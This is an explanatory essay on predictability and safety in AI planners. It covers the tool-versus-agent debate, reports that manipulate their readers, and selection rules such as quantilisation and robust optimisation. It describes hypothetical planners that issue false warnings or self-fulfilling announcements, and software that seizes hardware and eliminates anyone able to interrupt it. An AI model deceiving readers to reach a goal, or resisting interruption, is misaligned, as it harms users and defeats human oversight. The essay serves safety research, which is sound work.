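The purely gradient-based planner had the smallest overestimate at 10 steps and the largest at 20 and 30, but the differences were small. A planner that combined gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did. Much of the overestimate probably came from the model's estimate of everything that happens after the planned steps, which its designers had fitted to lean high. The overestimates rose with the number of steps, as they would if errors accumulated, but the longer plans also used different models. The experiment is therefore evidence that the predictions were generally too high, but only weak evidence that searching caused this.

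A common defence is to penalise uncertainty by training several models on the same data and subtracting a multiple of their disagreement from each plan's score. Suppose three models all predict a return of 10 for a familiar plan, but predict 20, 12 and 4 for an unusual one. The unusual plan has the higher average, 12 against 10. Its predictions differ by up to 16, so a penalty of a quarter of that gap lowers its score to 8, and the planner returns the familiar plan. The choice changes once the penalty exceeds an eighth of the gap, so a forecaster has to know both the models and the size of the penalty. The method also misses any error that the models share, and models trained on the same data may well share errors.

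Recent work has added other checks, but no defence has become standard. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) describes planners that favour plans resembling the recorded data, and a model trained further on sequences altered to cause prediction errors. The models tested in that paper couldn't detect adversarial plans themselves. Another method, ACID, adds a measure of mismatch to the objective that the planner minimises, and its developers reported gains with four world models.

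Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which concerns learned scores rather than learned predictions, one scorer was 88 per cent accurate on held-out data, yet its ranking of the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with the true ranking. Testing a whole episode can also hide errors, because a planner that replans every few steps has many chances to recover from a bad plan. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* instead carries out the plan the search has reached after each round, without replanning, which is a more relevant test for a planner that only hands over a complete plan.

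## Whether a planner that only reports is predictable

Karnofsky thought his loop would be safe in the right hands, however capable it was, because it ends by displaying a plan. He argued for this in his 2011 emails to Tallinn and again in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group that Yudkowsky had helped to found. The argument has four premises.

1. The loop only calculates and displays. It has no instruction to carry out a plan.
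2. Predicting the result of an action doesn't bring the result about.
3. The user states the goal, and can change it or add constraints and run the planner again.
4. The user sees the predicted consequences before acting.

Karnofsky agreed with Tallinn that such a machine would be "enormously dangerous", but he thought the danger lay in the user's aims, because the machine would help its user get whatever the user wanted.

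*Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his contrast between a "tool" and an "agent". Both first calculate the best action. The agent then carries it out, while the tool summarises it, along with its likely intermediate results and other high-scoring actions. On a single run with the same candidates, objective, world model and tie rule, both choose the same plan, so the plan is no easier to forecast when the planner only displays it. However, the user can read the displayed plan instead of forecasting it. How much that helps depends on the four premises.

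### Side effects of prediction

Tallinn doubted the second premise. He said that calculating an answer has to be safe too, and that a powerful program might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test an answer. He suggested that designers who believe their machine is safe should explain what guarantees that it would do no damage while working on a really hard question, such as whether a given program ever halts. The Busy Beaver contest shows that such questions can use up any amount of computing.

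Karnofsky replied that the test sounded reasonable for someone who already feared that their machine was unsafe, but he saw no such risk in his own. He argued that to compare actions, a computer must be able to estimate the consequences of each without performing it, as people do all the time. The prediction function would take digital descriptions of the action and the data and apply a formula to them, as computers already do with other complex formulas.

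Tallinn also suggested that a question-answering machine might have an implicit goal, such as making its answers true, and that nearly every AI system has parts that maximise something. Karnofsky had often heard this argument, but it had made sense to him only for programs designed to rewrite their own code or collect their own data. His planner would do neither, though if more data would help, it could display a suggestion to collect some, with its reasons.

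Tallinn objected that the machine was supposed to be as capable as people at every intellectual task, and he called its prediction function "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. Yudkowsky made a related point about the Rubik's Cube. People found short solutions for every position by doing research and writing new programs, so a planner that matched them would have to do the same, which is much more than applying a formula.

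The second premise holds for simple world models. A chess program that looks up positions in a table can't do anything else, and anyone can confirm this by reading its code. But nobody had written the prediction function that Karnofsky needed. He described it as the human method of prediction running on better hardware, so a designer would have to make the premise true of his planner. A forecaster who knew only the objective couldn't tell whether the designer had done so.

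### An outer program that acts

Tallinn's other objection concerned the first premise. In his exchange with Karnofsky, he imagined a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the planner for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. If the master program also sends the packets, the combined system acts on the world, even though the planner's code is unchanged.

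Karnofsky accepted that adding such a program was probably easy. He thought the program might achieve less than a rich and able-bodied person could, since it could only send data. He also doubted that sensible people would add one. Google Maps drives a car only if somebody connects it to the car, a step he called "neither easy nor tempting".

Tallinn answered that rival groups would be under pressure to cut the time their planners spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed, but thought that the first reckless owner of a planner would probably win with or without such changes. In his 2012 critique he added that a programmer who ignored ordinary caution would also ignore theories of AI safety. Both replies support his conclusion that the danger lies in the people involved.

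Tallinn and Karnofsky never settled how likely it was that the first general AI would be a planner that only reports, would have no side effects and would never help to create another kind of AI. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent. Karnofsky replied that any prediction can be rephrased as a long list of conditions.

The outer program also makes forecasting harder. The planner's data are fixed during a single run, but the world responds to each packet the outer program sends, so the next run may start from different data. To predict the tenth packet, a forecaster has to predict how the world will respond to the first nine.

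### What the user can see

Yudkowsky concentrated on the last two premises. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he identified four components that Karnofsky had named without explaining how they would work. The planner has to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without trying every possibility, and explain its choice to the user. The first three correspond to the objective, the world model and the search. The fourth lets the user judge a plan before acting on it.

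Explaining a plan can be very hard. If someone asks why Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, biologists may be unable to check the prediction.

The planner must also choose which consequences to show, because a complete list would never end. In Yudkowsky's example, two plans would rescue his grandmother from a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A planner without the information that people value music might not list that loss. It might also output a plan to free some computer storage without listing that the plan would erase everyone's music.

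This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because the same omission can make the plan bad and the display incomplete. Dantzig could reject 500 gallons of vinegar because the menu listed it. But suppose the 18 highest-scoring plans are visibly bad, the nineteenth does some harm that the display leaves out, and the twentieth is good. A careful user who rejects each visibly bad plan and runs the planner again will accept the nineteenth.

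Karnofsky answered with a procedure, using AIXI as the example because its formula is so precise.

1. The program calculates an optimal policy, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects. Fixed procedures do the printing and answering, with no utility function to guide them, and the program has no means of carrying out the policy.
2. People examine the policy. If it looks destructive, they adjust the program, for example by changing its objective, until the policy looks safe and desirable.
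3. People carry out the policy by other means.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they are confident in the program, and may then automate more of the work.

He claimed that this would let developers learn from experiments, instead of having to prove in advance that a design was safe.

Yudkowsky thought AIXI was a poor basis for a planner that only reports. AIXI's formula scores its own observations, so it can't represent a goal about the outside world. Its hypotheses can also describe the world in any way, so a fixed printing procedure has no definite format to translate. Karnofsky said he had chosen AIXI only for its clarity, and that ordinary software handles both difficulties. Google Maps, for example, has limited inputs, and nobody could follow its raw calculations, but its map shows the user what it predicts and why.

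Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning program in Netflix's competition to predict film ratings, which combined 107 algorithms. He thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky's intuition was that its developers had good tools for this. Neither offered evidence about the program, so the example doesn't settle much. Yudkowsky did not think the problem was hopeless, as his own plans involved keeping parts of an AI understandable to its programmers. He guessed that this might be 30 per cent of the total difficulty.

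### Reports as actions

A user who keeps receiving incomprehensible plans may add clarity to the objective. Yudkowsky warned that the planner would then choose among possible explanations by predicting what each would do to the reader, so displaying an explanation would become an action.

Viliam Bur, a reader of Yudkowsky's website, gave an example in the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*. A patient asks a planner for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner reports that he won't get rid of it and will soon die in terrible pain, and that the report is 99.999 per cent reliable. He is so horrified that he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

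Suppose the objective requires that the report come true and that the disease disappear, and then ranks the reports that meet both conditions by cost, lowest first.

| Report | Does it come true? | Is the disease gone? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This drug will cure you" | yes | yes | $10,000 |
| "You will recover without treatment" | no | no | nothing |
| "You will die soon" | yes, because he reads it | yes, along with the patient | nothing |

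The planner chooses the third report. Another reader objected that Bur's version is false by the planner's own standard, because it says the patient will not get rid of the disease. The table leaves out that claim, which fixes the example.

The result depends on the objective omitting the patient's survival, the world model predicting his reaction, and the planner scoring what happens after he reads the report. The omission is an ordinary mistake, which the author could correct by requiring the patient to survive. If the planner scored each report as though nobody would read it, "You will die soon" would be false for a patient who was not about to die, so the planner could no longer choose that report.

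Participants disagreed about whether a planner would take the reader's reaction into account. One argued that a tool would choose an answer separately from choosing how to present it, and that a programmer would have to deliberately add the dangerous behaviour. Another replied that a general predictor could learn about its own influence by default, since its past reports and their effects are ordinary facts about the world. Who is right depends on the design, so a forecaster has to know how the prediction function treats the planner's own output.

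An objective that rewards only accuracy can have the same problem. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing this month. If the planner announces 10 per cent, depositors stay calm. If it announces 100 per cent, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. The planner tries to minimise the average squared error,

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

where q is the probability it announces and p is the true probability of failure.

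| Announcement | Chance of failure once people read it | Error if people read it | Error if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.90 |

A planner that accounts for how readers will react to its report announces a 100 per cent chance that the bank will fail, and the announcement causes the failure. The announcement is perfectly accurate, and a forecaster who knew how depositors would react could have predicted it from the planner's objective.

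The discussion of Bur's example included a remedy, which is for the user to ask for the prediction that would be most accurate if a random event caused everyone to discard it unread. The planner then uses the last column and announces 10 per cent. This forecast may be wrong if people do read it and react, because it was chosen to be accurate if nobody reads it.

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* suggests that a system's answers might also lead users to ask easier questions, or that the system might simplify the world to make it easier to predict. Both would help a planner that adds up its accuracy over many questions, but a planner that scores each question separately gains nothing from making the next one easier.

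### Solving a problem and steering the world

Joar Skalse (2019), an AI safety researcher, argued in *Two senses of “optimizer”* that people use “optimizer” for two kinds of system. One is a system that solves a formal optimisation problem, such as a program that maximises a linear function within linear constraints. The other pushes its surroundings in a particular direction, as people do.

A system can run an optimisation algorithm without steering its surroundings, or the reverse. If someone connects a linear solver to a robot's controls, there is no reason to expect its solutions to move the robot towards anything, unless the connection is designed especially cleverly. A simple learning program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation will come to steer its surroundings without running any optimisation algorithm internally.

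Skalse thought that some arguments about AI risk move from the first meaning to the second without explanation. His main example was a passage in *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about software that plans its own search for a solution, including what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. While looking for a plan likely to find a solution in time, the software might come up with one that begins by acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. Skalse objected that running a powerful search doesn't imply choosing outputs for their effect on the world. For example, a machine that only solves linear programs may well be better at solving them than one that also steers its surroundings by trying to stop people from switching it off.

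One reader suggested a way to fill the gap. Suppose the software looks for a faster program by predicting which candidate would deliver the answer soonest. One candidate might make the computer's circuits emit radio waves, reach a nearby router, and order extra hardware over the internet. The software would choose that candidate if it delivered the answer sooner than the others. The remedy is to score each program with a fixed formula that estimates its speed, so that outside help doesn't raise its score.

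Besides a powerful search, Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires that the software score its own methods by their real effects and that some of the methods it considers reach outside the computer. Karnofsky's loop goes through a fixed list, so it does not choose its own search method. A practical planner can't check the whole list and may have to manage its search, so Bostrom's warning is more relevant to it.

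Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the distinction was important but thought it might be a difference in what the solver knows about its environment. His example was a SAT solver, a program that searches for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. If the formula described how the world works, and a very powerful solver had to find actions that achieved some goal, the solver would look like the second kind of optimiser.

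The formula "x or y" is true when x is true, when y is true, or when both are, so as a logic puzzle it has three equally good answers. If x stands for "turn the key" and y for "break down the door", each answer becomes a plan for getting into a house. The solver's calculation is the same, but one of the three plans is to break down the door without trying the key. Someone who knows only the formula can't predict which answer the solver will return.

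Another reader asked Shah how he would classify a solver that found such plans without carrying them out. He leaned towards the first kind, and added that a solver acting in the world now seemed to him to belong to both. The reporting planner is a borderline case of this sort, and a forecaster who knows the formula and what its variables mean learns little more from the label.

Another objection was that every optimiser of the first kind is already one of the second. An algorithm has to run on a physical computer, which optimises the matter in contact with it by changing the state of its own parts. The boundary between a computer and its surroundings is never perfect, so the objector thought the distinction could give false reassurance.

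Skalse replied that any solver can be described this way, but that doing so is often misleading. Others pointed out that changing something is different from optimising it. One could rig a computer so that running any solver blew a fuse, but the solver would not have selected its answer for that effect. Engineers still worry about imperfect boundaries, because a running processor gives off heat and radio waves, which attackers have used to recover secret keys.

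An outside effect matters for predicting the solver's answer only if it enters the comparison between candidates. If the fuse blows whichever answer the solver returns, that effect can't change the answer. In the search for a faster program, the radio waves can determine which program wins because they shorten the predicted time.

### Three diet planners

A diet planner can give its user a list of foods under three quite different objectives.

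The first objective, Stigler's, is to find the cheapest combination of foods that supplies fixed amounts of certain nutrients. The prices and nutrient figures may be wrong, but the reader's reactions can't affect the output because they aren't part of the calculation. A forecaster with the figures can work out the lowest cost, test which foods must appear, and predict the exact diet unless several diets tie for the lowest cost.

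The second planner scores each diet by how much weight the user would lose by following it. The third scores each possible report by how much weight the user will lose after reading it. Suppose the planners consider these reports.

| Report | Loss if the reader follows the diet | Chance that the reader follows it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict diet, described accurately | 10 kg | 10% | 1 kg |
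| mild diet, described accurately | 4 kg | 80% | 3.2 kg |
| strict diet, with a false warning about the reader's heart | 10 kg | 50% | 5 kg |

(For simplicity, readers who don't follow the diet lose nothing.)

The second planner returns the strict diet. To predict this, a forecaster has to know how the planner's world model predicts weight loss, but not how persuasive the report will be, because the false warning leaves the score at 10 kg. In Karnofsky's design, a fixed procedure writes the description after the planner has chosen the diet, so the planner doesn't search over wordings. He is right that there is no reason to expect trickery in this planner's display. The plan itself may still involve deceiving other people. For example, a planner that maximises the price of a house may recommend misleading the buyer, and the user will notice only if the display includes that step.

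By the test for properties, the third planner is certain to return the false warning, which scores 5 kg, because no accurate report on the list scores more than 3.2 kg. A forecaster whose knowledge of the readers is as good as the planner's world model can predict the report's effect, but has no reason to expect the report to be true. If the author bans false statements, the mild diet scores highest, unless the list also includes a true but frightening selection of facts that raises the chance of readers following the strict diet above 32 per cent.

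Karnofsky's pseudocode could describe either of the last two planners. A reader of his 2012 critique pointed out that the prediction function might calculate what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if the program outputs it. Karnofsky evidently meant the first. The objective can be identical in both cases, so a forecaster has to examine the world model to find out which outcome the planner predicts.

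More recent proposals try to remove the choice of action. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities. This is closer to Karnofsky's prediction function than to his whole loop. Its answers would still need protection against the bank problem, because people would read them. Tallinn's objection also remains. A user could ask for the probability of success given each of many actions and choose the action with the highest probability, which would rebuild Karnofsky's loop around the predictor.

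## Selection rules that give up the maximum for predictability

An author who suspects a mistake in an objective or a world model but can't find it can still change the planner's rule of returning the highest-scoring candidate. The planner can instead leave out some candidates, stop at one that is good enough, choose partly at random, or judge each candidate by its worst case. All of these rules can lower the score, and they differ in what they let a forecaster predict.

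### Hard constraints

A hard constraint removes every candidate that breaks a rule before the planner compares scores, so the output obeys the rule. If the van's owner forbids loads of more than 8 units, a forecaster can be sure the load will weigh at most 8 without knowing the objective, the search method or the tie rule.

The cost of a constraint is the difference between the best score overall and the best score among the candidates that obey it.

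| Rule | Load returned | Score given up |
|---|---|---|
| at most 8 units | {B, D} | 0 |
| D stays behind | {B, C} | 10 |
| at most 6 units | {D} | 40 |

The first rule costs nothing because one of the two optima already obeys it.

A constraint guarantees only that its stated limit will be met. When Dantzig limited the bouillon cubes in his computed diet, the new solution met the limit but replaced them with bran. Yudkowsky's cauldron-filler stayed within its 50-kilogram limit and still flooded the workshop.

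A planner can directly check a rule about the candidate itself, such as a limit on its weight, but it can check a rule about consequences, such as "everything arrives intact", only against its world model. The rule about consequences therefore guarantees only that the planner predicts an intact delivery.

Programs that use language models often enforce a constraint with a trained filter, which makes mistakes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies best-of-n selection with such a filter. The program discards the sampled answers that the filter classifies as unsafe, then picks from the rest as usual. The output always passes the filter but may still be unsafe.

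In their simulation, 39 per cent of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1 per cent were unsafe but passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe candidates that passed were worth less than the safe ones, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 8,192 raised the share of unsafe outputs from 2.3 to 99.96 per cent and lowered the average true reward from 0.79 to 0.20. A longer list is more likely to include an unsafe candidate that outscores every safe one, like the flawed answer in the earlier best-of-n example.

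The effect was smaller with a real language model, and its direction depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from tests of harmful behaviour, and used a separate classifier to judge safety. With one reward model, the unsafe share of outputs rose from 9.1 per cent with one candidate to 13.4 per cent with 256. With another reward model, on the same answers and with the same filter, it fell to 6.8 per cent. Predicting the unsafe share therefore requires knowing how the objective ranks the unsafe answers that pass the filter, as well as how often the filter fails.

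### Accepting anything good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing an option that is good enough instead of the best one. The simplest version returns the first candidate that scores at or above a threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes the target as a range of outcomes, so that reaching the range changes what the agent does next.

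| Threshold | Acceptable loads | Returned in the table's original order | Returned in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | none | none | none |
| 90 | {B, D}, {C, D} | {B, D} | {C, D} |
| 80 | these and {B, C} | {B, C} | {C, D} |
| 50 | six of the ten | {D} | {C, D} |

The objective predicts less about the output as the threshold falls, because more loads are acceptable and the search order determines which one is returned. In the property test, a property P is now certain only if the best candidate without it scores below the threshold. The best load without D scores 80, so D is certain to be on board if the threshold is above 80, but not if it is exactly 80. A forecaster who knows the search order can still work out the load, often with less effort because the search stops early.

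Satisficing also gives an answer in some cases where maximising gives none. If EverBetter Wine gains one point a day and its owner considers the days in order, a threshold of 50 selects day 50.

A threshold that is too high causes the opposite problem. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a program that learns the value of its actions by trying them and stops exploring once it finds one above the threshold. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, exploration in such a program doesn't settle if the threshold is too high.

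A modest goal differs from a satisficing rule because a planner with a modest goal can still maximise. In another version of the cauldron story, Yudkowsky supposes that the objective is 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water can't raise the score. But the planner can't be certain of success, so it maximises its average score, which here is the probability of success. It will build helpers that keep refilling the cauldron if that works 99.99 per cent of the time and adding four buckets and stopping works only 99.9 per cent of the time.

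The argument requires that some extreme plan raises the predicted probability, even if only slightly, and that the planner takes the difference into account. If the programmer rounded every probability to the nearest per cent, the two plans would tie, and the tie rule would choose between them.

A true satisficer would accept any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of success. It neither prefers nor excludes plans that use the helpers. Yudkowsky points out that an earlier stage of the program might favour such a plan for an unrelated reason, such as saving disk space while proposing plans. A plan to build a second machine that does maximise could also be acceptable. A forecaster has to know how the program generates its proposals, unless they come from a fixed list, where anyone can check which acceptable plan comes first.

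### Drawing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor developed quantilisation at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. It selects an option by random draw instead of by its order in the list. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a way to make satisficing precise.

The author first supplies a base distribution, γ, which gives each candidate a probability. It might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action. The planner then

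1. sorts the candidates by score,
2. takes them from the top until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, counting only part of the last one if necessary, and
3. draws one of them at random, in proportion to the base probabilities it counted.

When q is 100 per cent, the planner draws from the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it ends up returning the best candidate with nonzero base probability.

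Suppose the base distribution gives each of the van's ten loads a probability of 10 per cent. With q at 25 per cent, the planner returns {B, D} and {C, D} 40 per cent of the time each and {B, C} the other 20 per cent. The average score is then 88. It falls to 74 with q at 50 per cent and to 51 with q at 100 per cent.

The randomness rules out any certain forecast of the exact output, but it comes with a bound on harm. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser returns candidate a. The final draw divides each base probability it counted by q, so for every candidate

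Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all candidates gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

A quantiliser draws at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of drawing from the whole distribution. If one base action in 10,000 is harmful and q is 1 per cent, the chance of harm is at most 100 × 1/10,000, or 1 per cent. It reaches that limit only if every harmful action is in the top 1 per cent. A maximiser would be certain to cause harm if the top-scoring action were harmful. Best-of-n selection has the same kind of bound, with n in place of 1/q.

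No rule that offers this guarantee for every possible cost has a higher average score than the quantiliser. If a rule chose some action a with probability above γ(a)/q, the guarantee would fail for a cost that only a incurs. The quantiliser starts with the highest-scoring action and works down, giving each action as much probability as this limit allows until the probabilities sum to 1.

A forecaster can apply the bound without knowing the objective, because the prediction comes entirely from the base distribution. If a base draw has some property with probability p, the output has it with probability at most p/q. The random draw alone offers little protection. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes quantilisers with a uniform base distribution among the decision rules covered by the counting argument from Pac-Man.

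### What the base distribution has to supply

Nobody knows how to write down a distribution of safe actions. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) suggests training a language model on human writing and prompting it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. The model might instead describe someone who only believes they are good. As q becomes very small, the quantilizer selects increasingly strange outputs, which could include the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a capable biologist.

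Very accurate imitation causes a different difficulty. If a model assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to a person taking a particular action, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent still returns that action at least 90 per cent of the time, because it can raise the combined probability of the alternatives at most a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

Jermyn also doubts that the gain is worth the computation. Finding an output in the top 1 per cent takes about 100 draws, and finding one in the top billionth takes about a billion. A reader replied that quantilisers are meant for tasks that need only mild selection, and that they should be compared with planners that don't imitate people at all. According to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

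Quantilisation is unsuitable for some tasks because the base distribution contains too few adequate solutions. Suppose one base action in a million solves the problem. Then q can be at most two in a million if the quantiliser is to have an even chance of returning a solution. If one base action in 10,000 is harmful, the bound on the probability of harm is 50, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. If only one in 100 million is harmful, the bound is 0.5 per cent. Quantilisation therefore suits tasks for which harmful actions are much rarer than adequate ones in the base distribution.

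The result can also get much worse while the bound on cost holds. Suppose half the base actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden cost of 100, so the average net effect is zero. If the harmful half score higher, a quantiliser with q at 50 per cent returns only harmful actions. The average cost doubles from 50 to 100, which the bound allows, but there are no longer any benefits to offset it, so the average net effect falls from zero to a loss of 100.

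Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilisation offers the best guarantee if hidden benefits have an upper limit and the base distribution does well enough on average. If hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution offers any guarantee.

Carey also tested the method on three games whose objectives he had deliberately misstated. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line quickly, but the objective rewarded it for being far to the right. Programs trained to maximise the objectives exploited them in all three games and did badly at the real task. The quantilisers, which copied only the highest-scoring part of recorded human play, did better than the maximisers in every game. However, they clearly beat copying all the recordings in only one game, with q at 1 per cent, and did somewhat worse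 in the other two, so most of the improvement over maximising evidently came from copying people.

### Many decisions in a row

If a planner quantilises each of a series of decisions and the costs add up, the total is at most 1/q times the base total. The bound is much weaker when the cost depends on the combination of decisions. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half, and q is 50 per cent. Quantilising can double the probability of either choice, which makes it certain. A particular sequence of 20 trades, which has a probability of about one in a million under the base distribution, can therefore become certain.

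Quantilising the whole series at once restores the bound but gives up more of the score. Suppose the planner picks two numbers between 0 and 1, its score is their sum, and the base distribution is uniform.

| Method, with q at one eighth | Average score | Largest possible increase in expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| each number separately | 1.88 | 64 times |
| both numbers together | 1.67 | 8 times |

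The programmer has to choose which decisions belong to the same series, and for a planner in regular use, that series may include all of its decisions.

### The best worst case

A robust planner scores each candidate under several objectives or world models and returns the candidate whose lowest score is highest. If the true objective or world model is among those considered, the output's true value is at least its lowest score.

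The van's owner might worry that some items will spoil and arrive worthless.

| Possibilities considered | {A, D} | {B, D} | {C, D} | Load returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing spoils | 60 | 90 | 90 | {B, D} or {C, D} |
| nothing spoils, or B does | 60 | 50 | 90 | {C, D} |
| nothing spoils, or B does, or C does | 60 | 50 | 50 | {A, D} |

Protecting against B spoiling loses no points and settles the tie. Protecting against either item spoiling loses 30 points whenever both arrive intact, and puts A on the van for the first time. The planner still maximises, but its objective is now the lowest score in each row of possibilities. A forecaster who knows the set of possibilities can use the same tests as before, but one who knows only the original objective may be badly wrong.

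Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every objective that has a given correlation, r, with the one the author wrote. They measure the correlation on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as an existing controller. They prove that the true improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations, is at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(d − g²),

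where g is the gain on the written objective and d measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference. The new policy must never do anything that the reference policy never does, since the correlation says nothing about such actions and their worst case has no limit.

For example, a modest plan might have g = 1 and d = 2, and an ambitious one g = 2 and d = 13.

| Assumed correlation r | Guarantee for the modest plan | Guarantee for the ambitious plan | Choice |
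|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.20 | −1.20 | keep the reference policy |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.20 | modest |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.49 | ambitious |

The output depends on r, which the author can't measure without knowing the true objective. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst case, which was 0.3 for a traffic simulation, 0.7 for a pandemic and 0.9 for glucose control. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r.

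Their robust policies had better worst cases than policies from an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, as expected from training that targeted the worst case. A more informative test used 1,000 randomly drawn objectives at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the robust policy had the highest average score and the lowest variance over much of the range of correlations. A variant that assumed the true objective was a weighted sum of known features performed worse when the true objective included features that were missing in training.

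Quantilisation is itself a robust rule for one set of hidden costs, those that average at most k under the base distribution. Carey's account implies that a quantiliser, with a q that depends on k, has the best worst case over that set. Whoever uses the rule still has to choose the base distribution and k, just as Liu and colleagues had to choose the reference policy and r.

### What the rules cost

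*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example small enough for comparing all of these rules. A language model can give three answers, and the objective is 0.6 times an answer's true value plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | Base probability | True value | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
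| second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The results of each rule can be calculated by arithmetic. The robust planner allows for different weights on the true value, and the irrelevant feature gets the remaining weight.

| Rule | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| draw from the base distribution | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| maximise | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| forbid the third answer, then maximise | 0.62 | 0.90 |
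| accept 0.6 or more, trying the first answer first | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| accept 0.6 or more, trying the third answer first | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| quantilise with q at 50% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| quantilise with q at 10% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| quantilise with q at 2% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| best worst case, weights from 0.6 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| best worst case, weights from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Giving up 0.02 of the score more than doubles the true value, but every rule except the outright ban also has a setting that returns the third answer. The ban works only if the author already knows which answer is bad. If the third answer had been a discovery like Massalin's four-instruction program, the settings that look best here would have mostly or entirely suppressed it.

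An earlier theorem by Marklund and colleagues suggested that maximising almost any objective leads to catastrophe in complicated settings, but they are more hopeful about planners that stay close to a base distribution. They prove that, however little information an objective is allowed to contain about its author's wishes, some objective within that limit improves on present performance if the planner stays close enough to the base distribution. The proof assumes that some of the policies an uninformed planner might choose are truly better than others.

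Staying close to the base distribution helps mainly when the objective's errors concern rare outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed objectives for the same set of outputs, whose average true reward is 0.31 before selection. The first objective overrates rare, poor outputs. As the number of samples grew, choosing the highest-scoring one raised the true reward to about 0.68 and then lowered it towards 0.10, while a rule that limited how far the base probabilities could shift ended at 0.60. The second objective overrates an output that was already common, and under it the limited rule achieved a score of 0.87 but drove the true reward down to 0.04. A quantiliser has the same weakness, since an output with a base probability of 30 per cent can become certain once q is 30 per cent or less.
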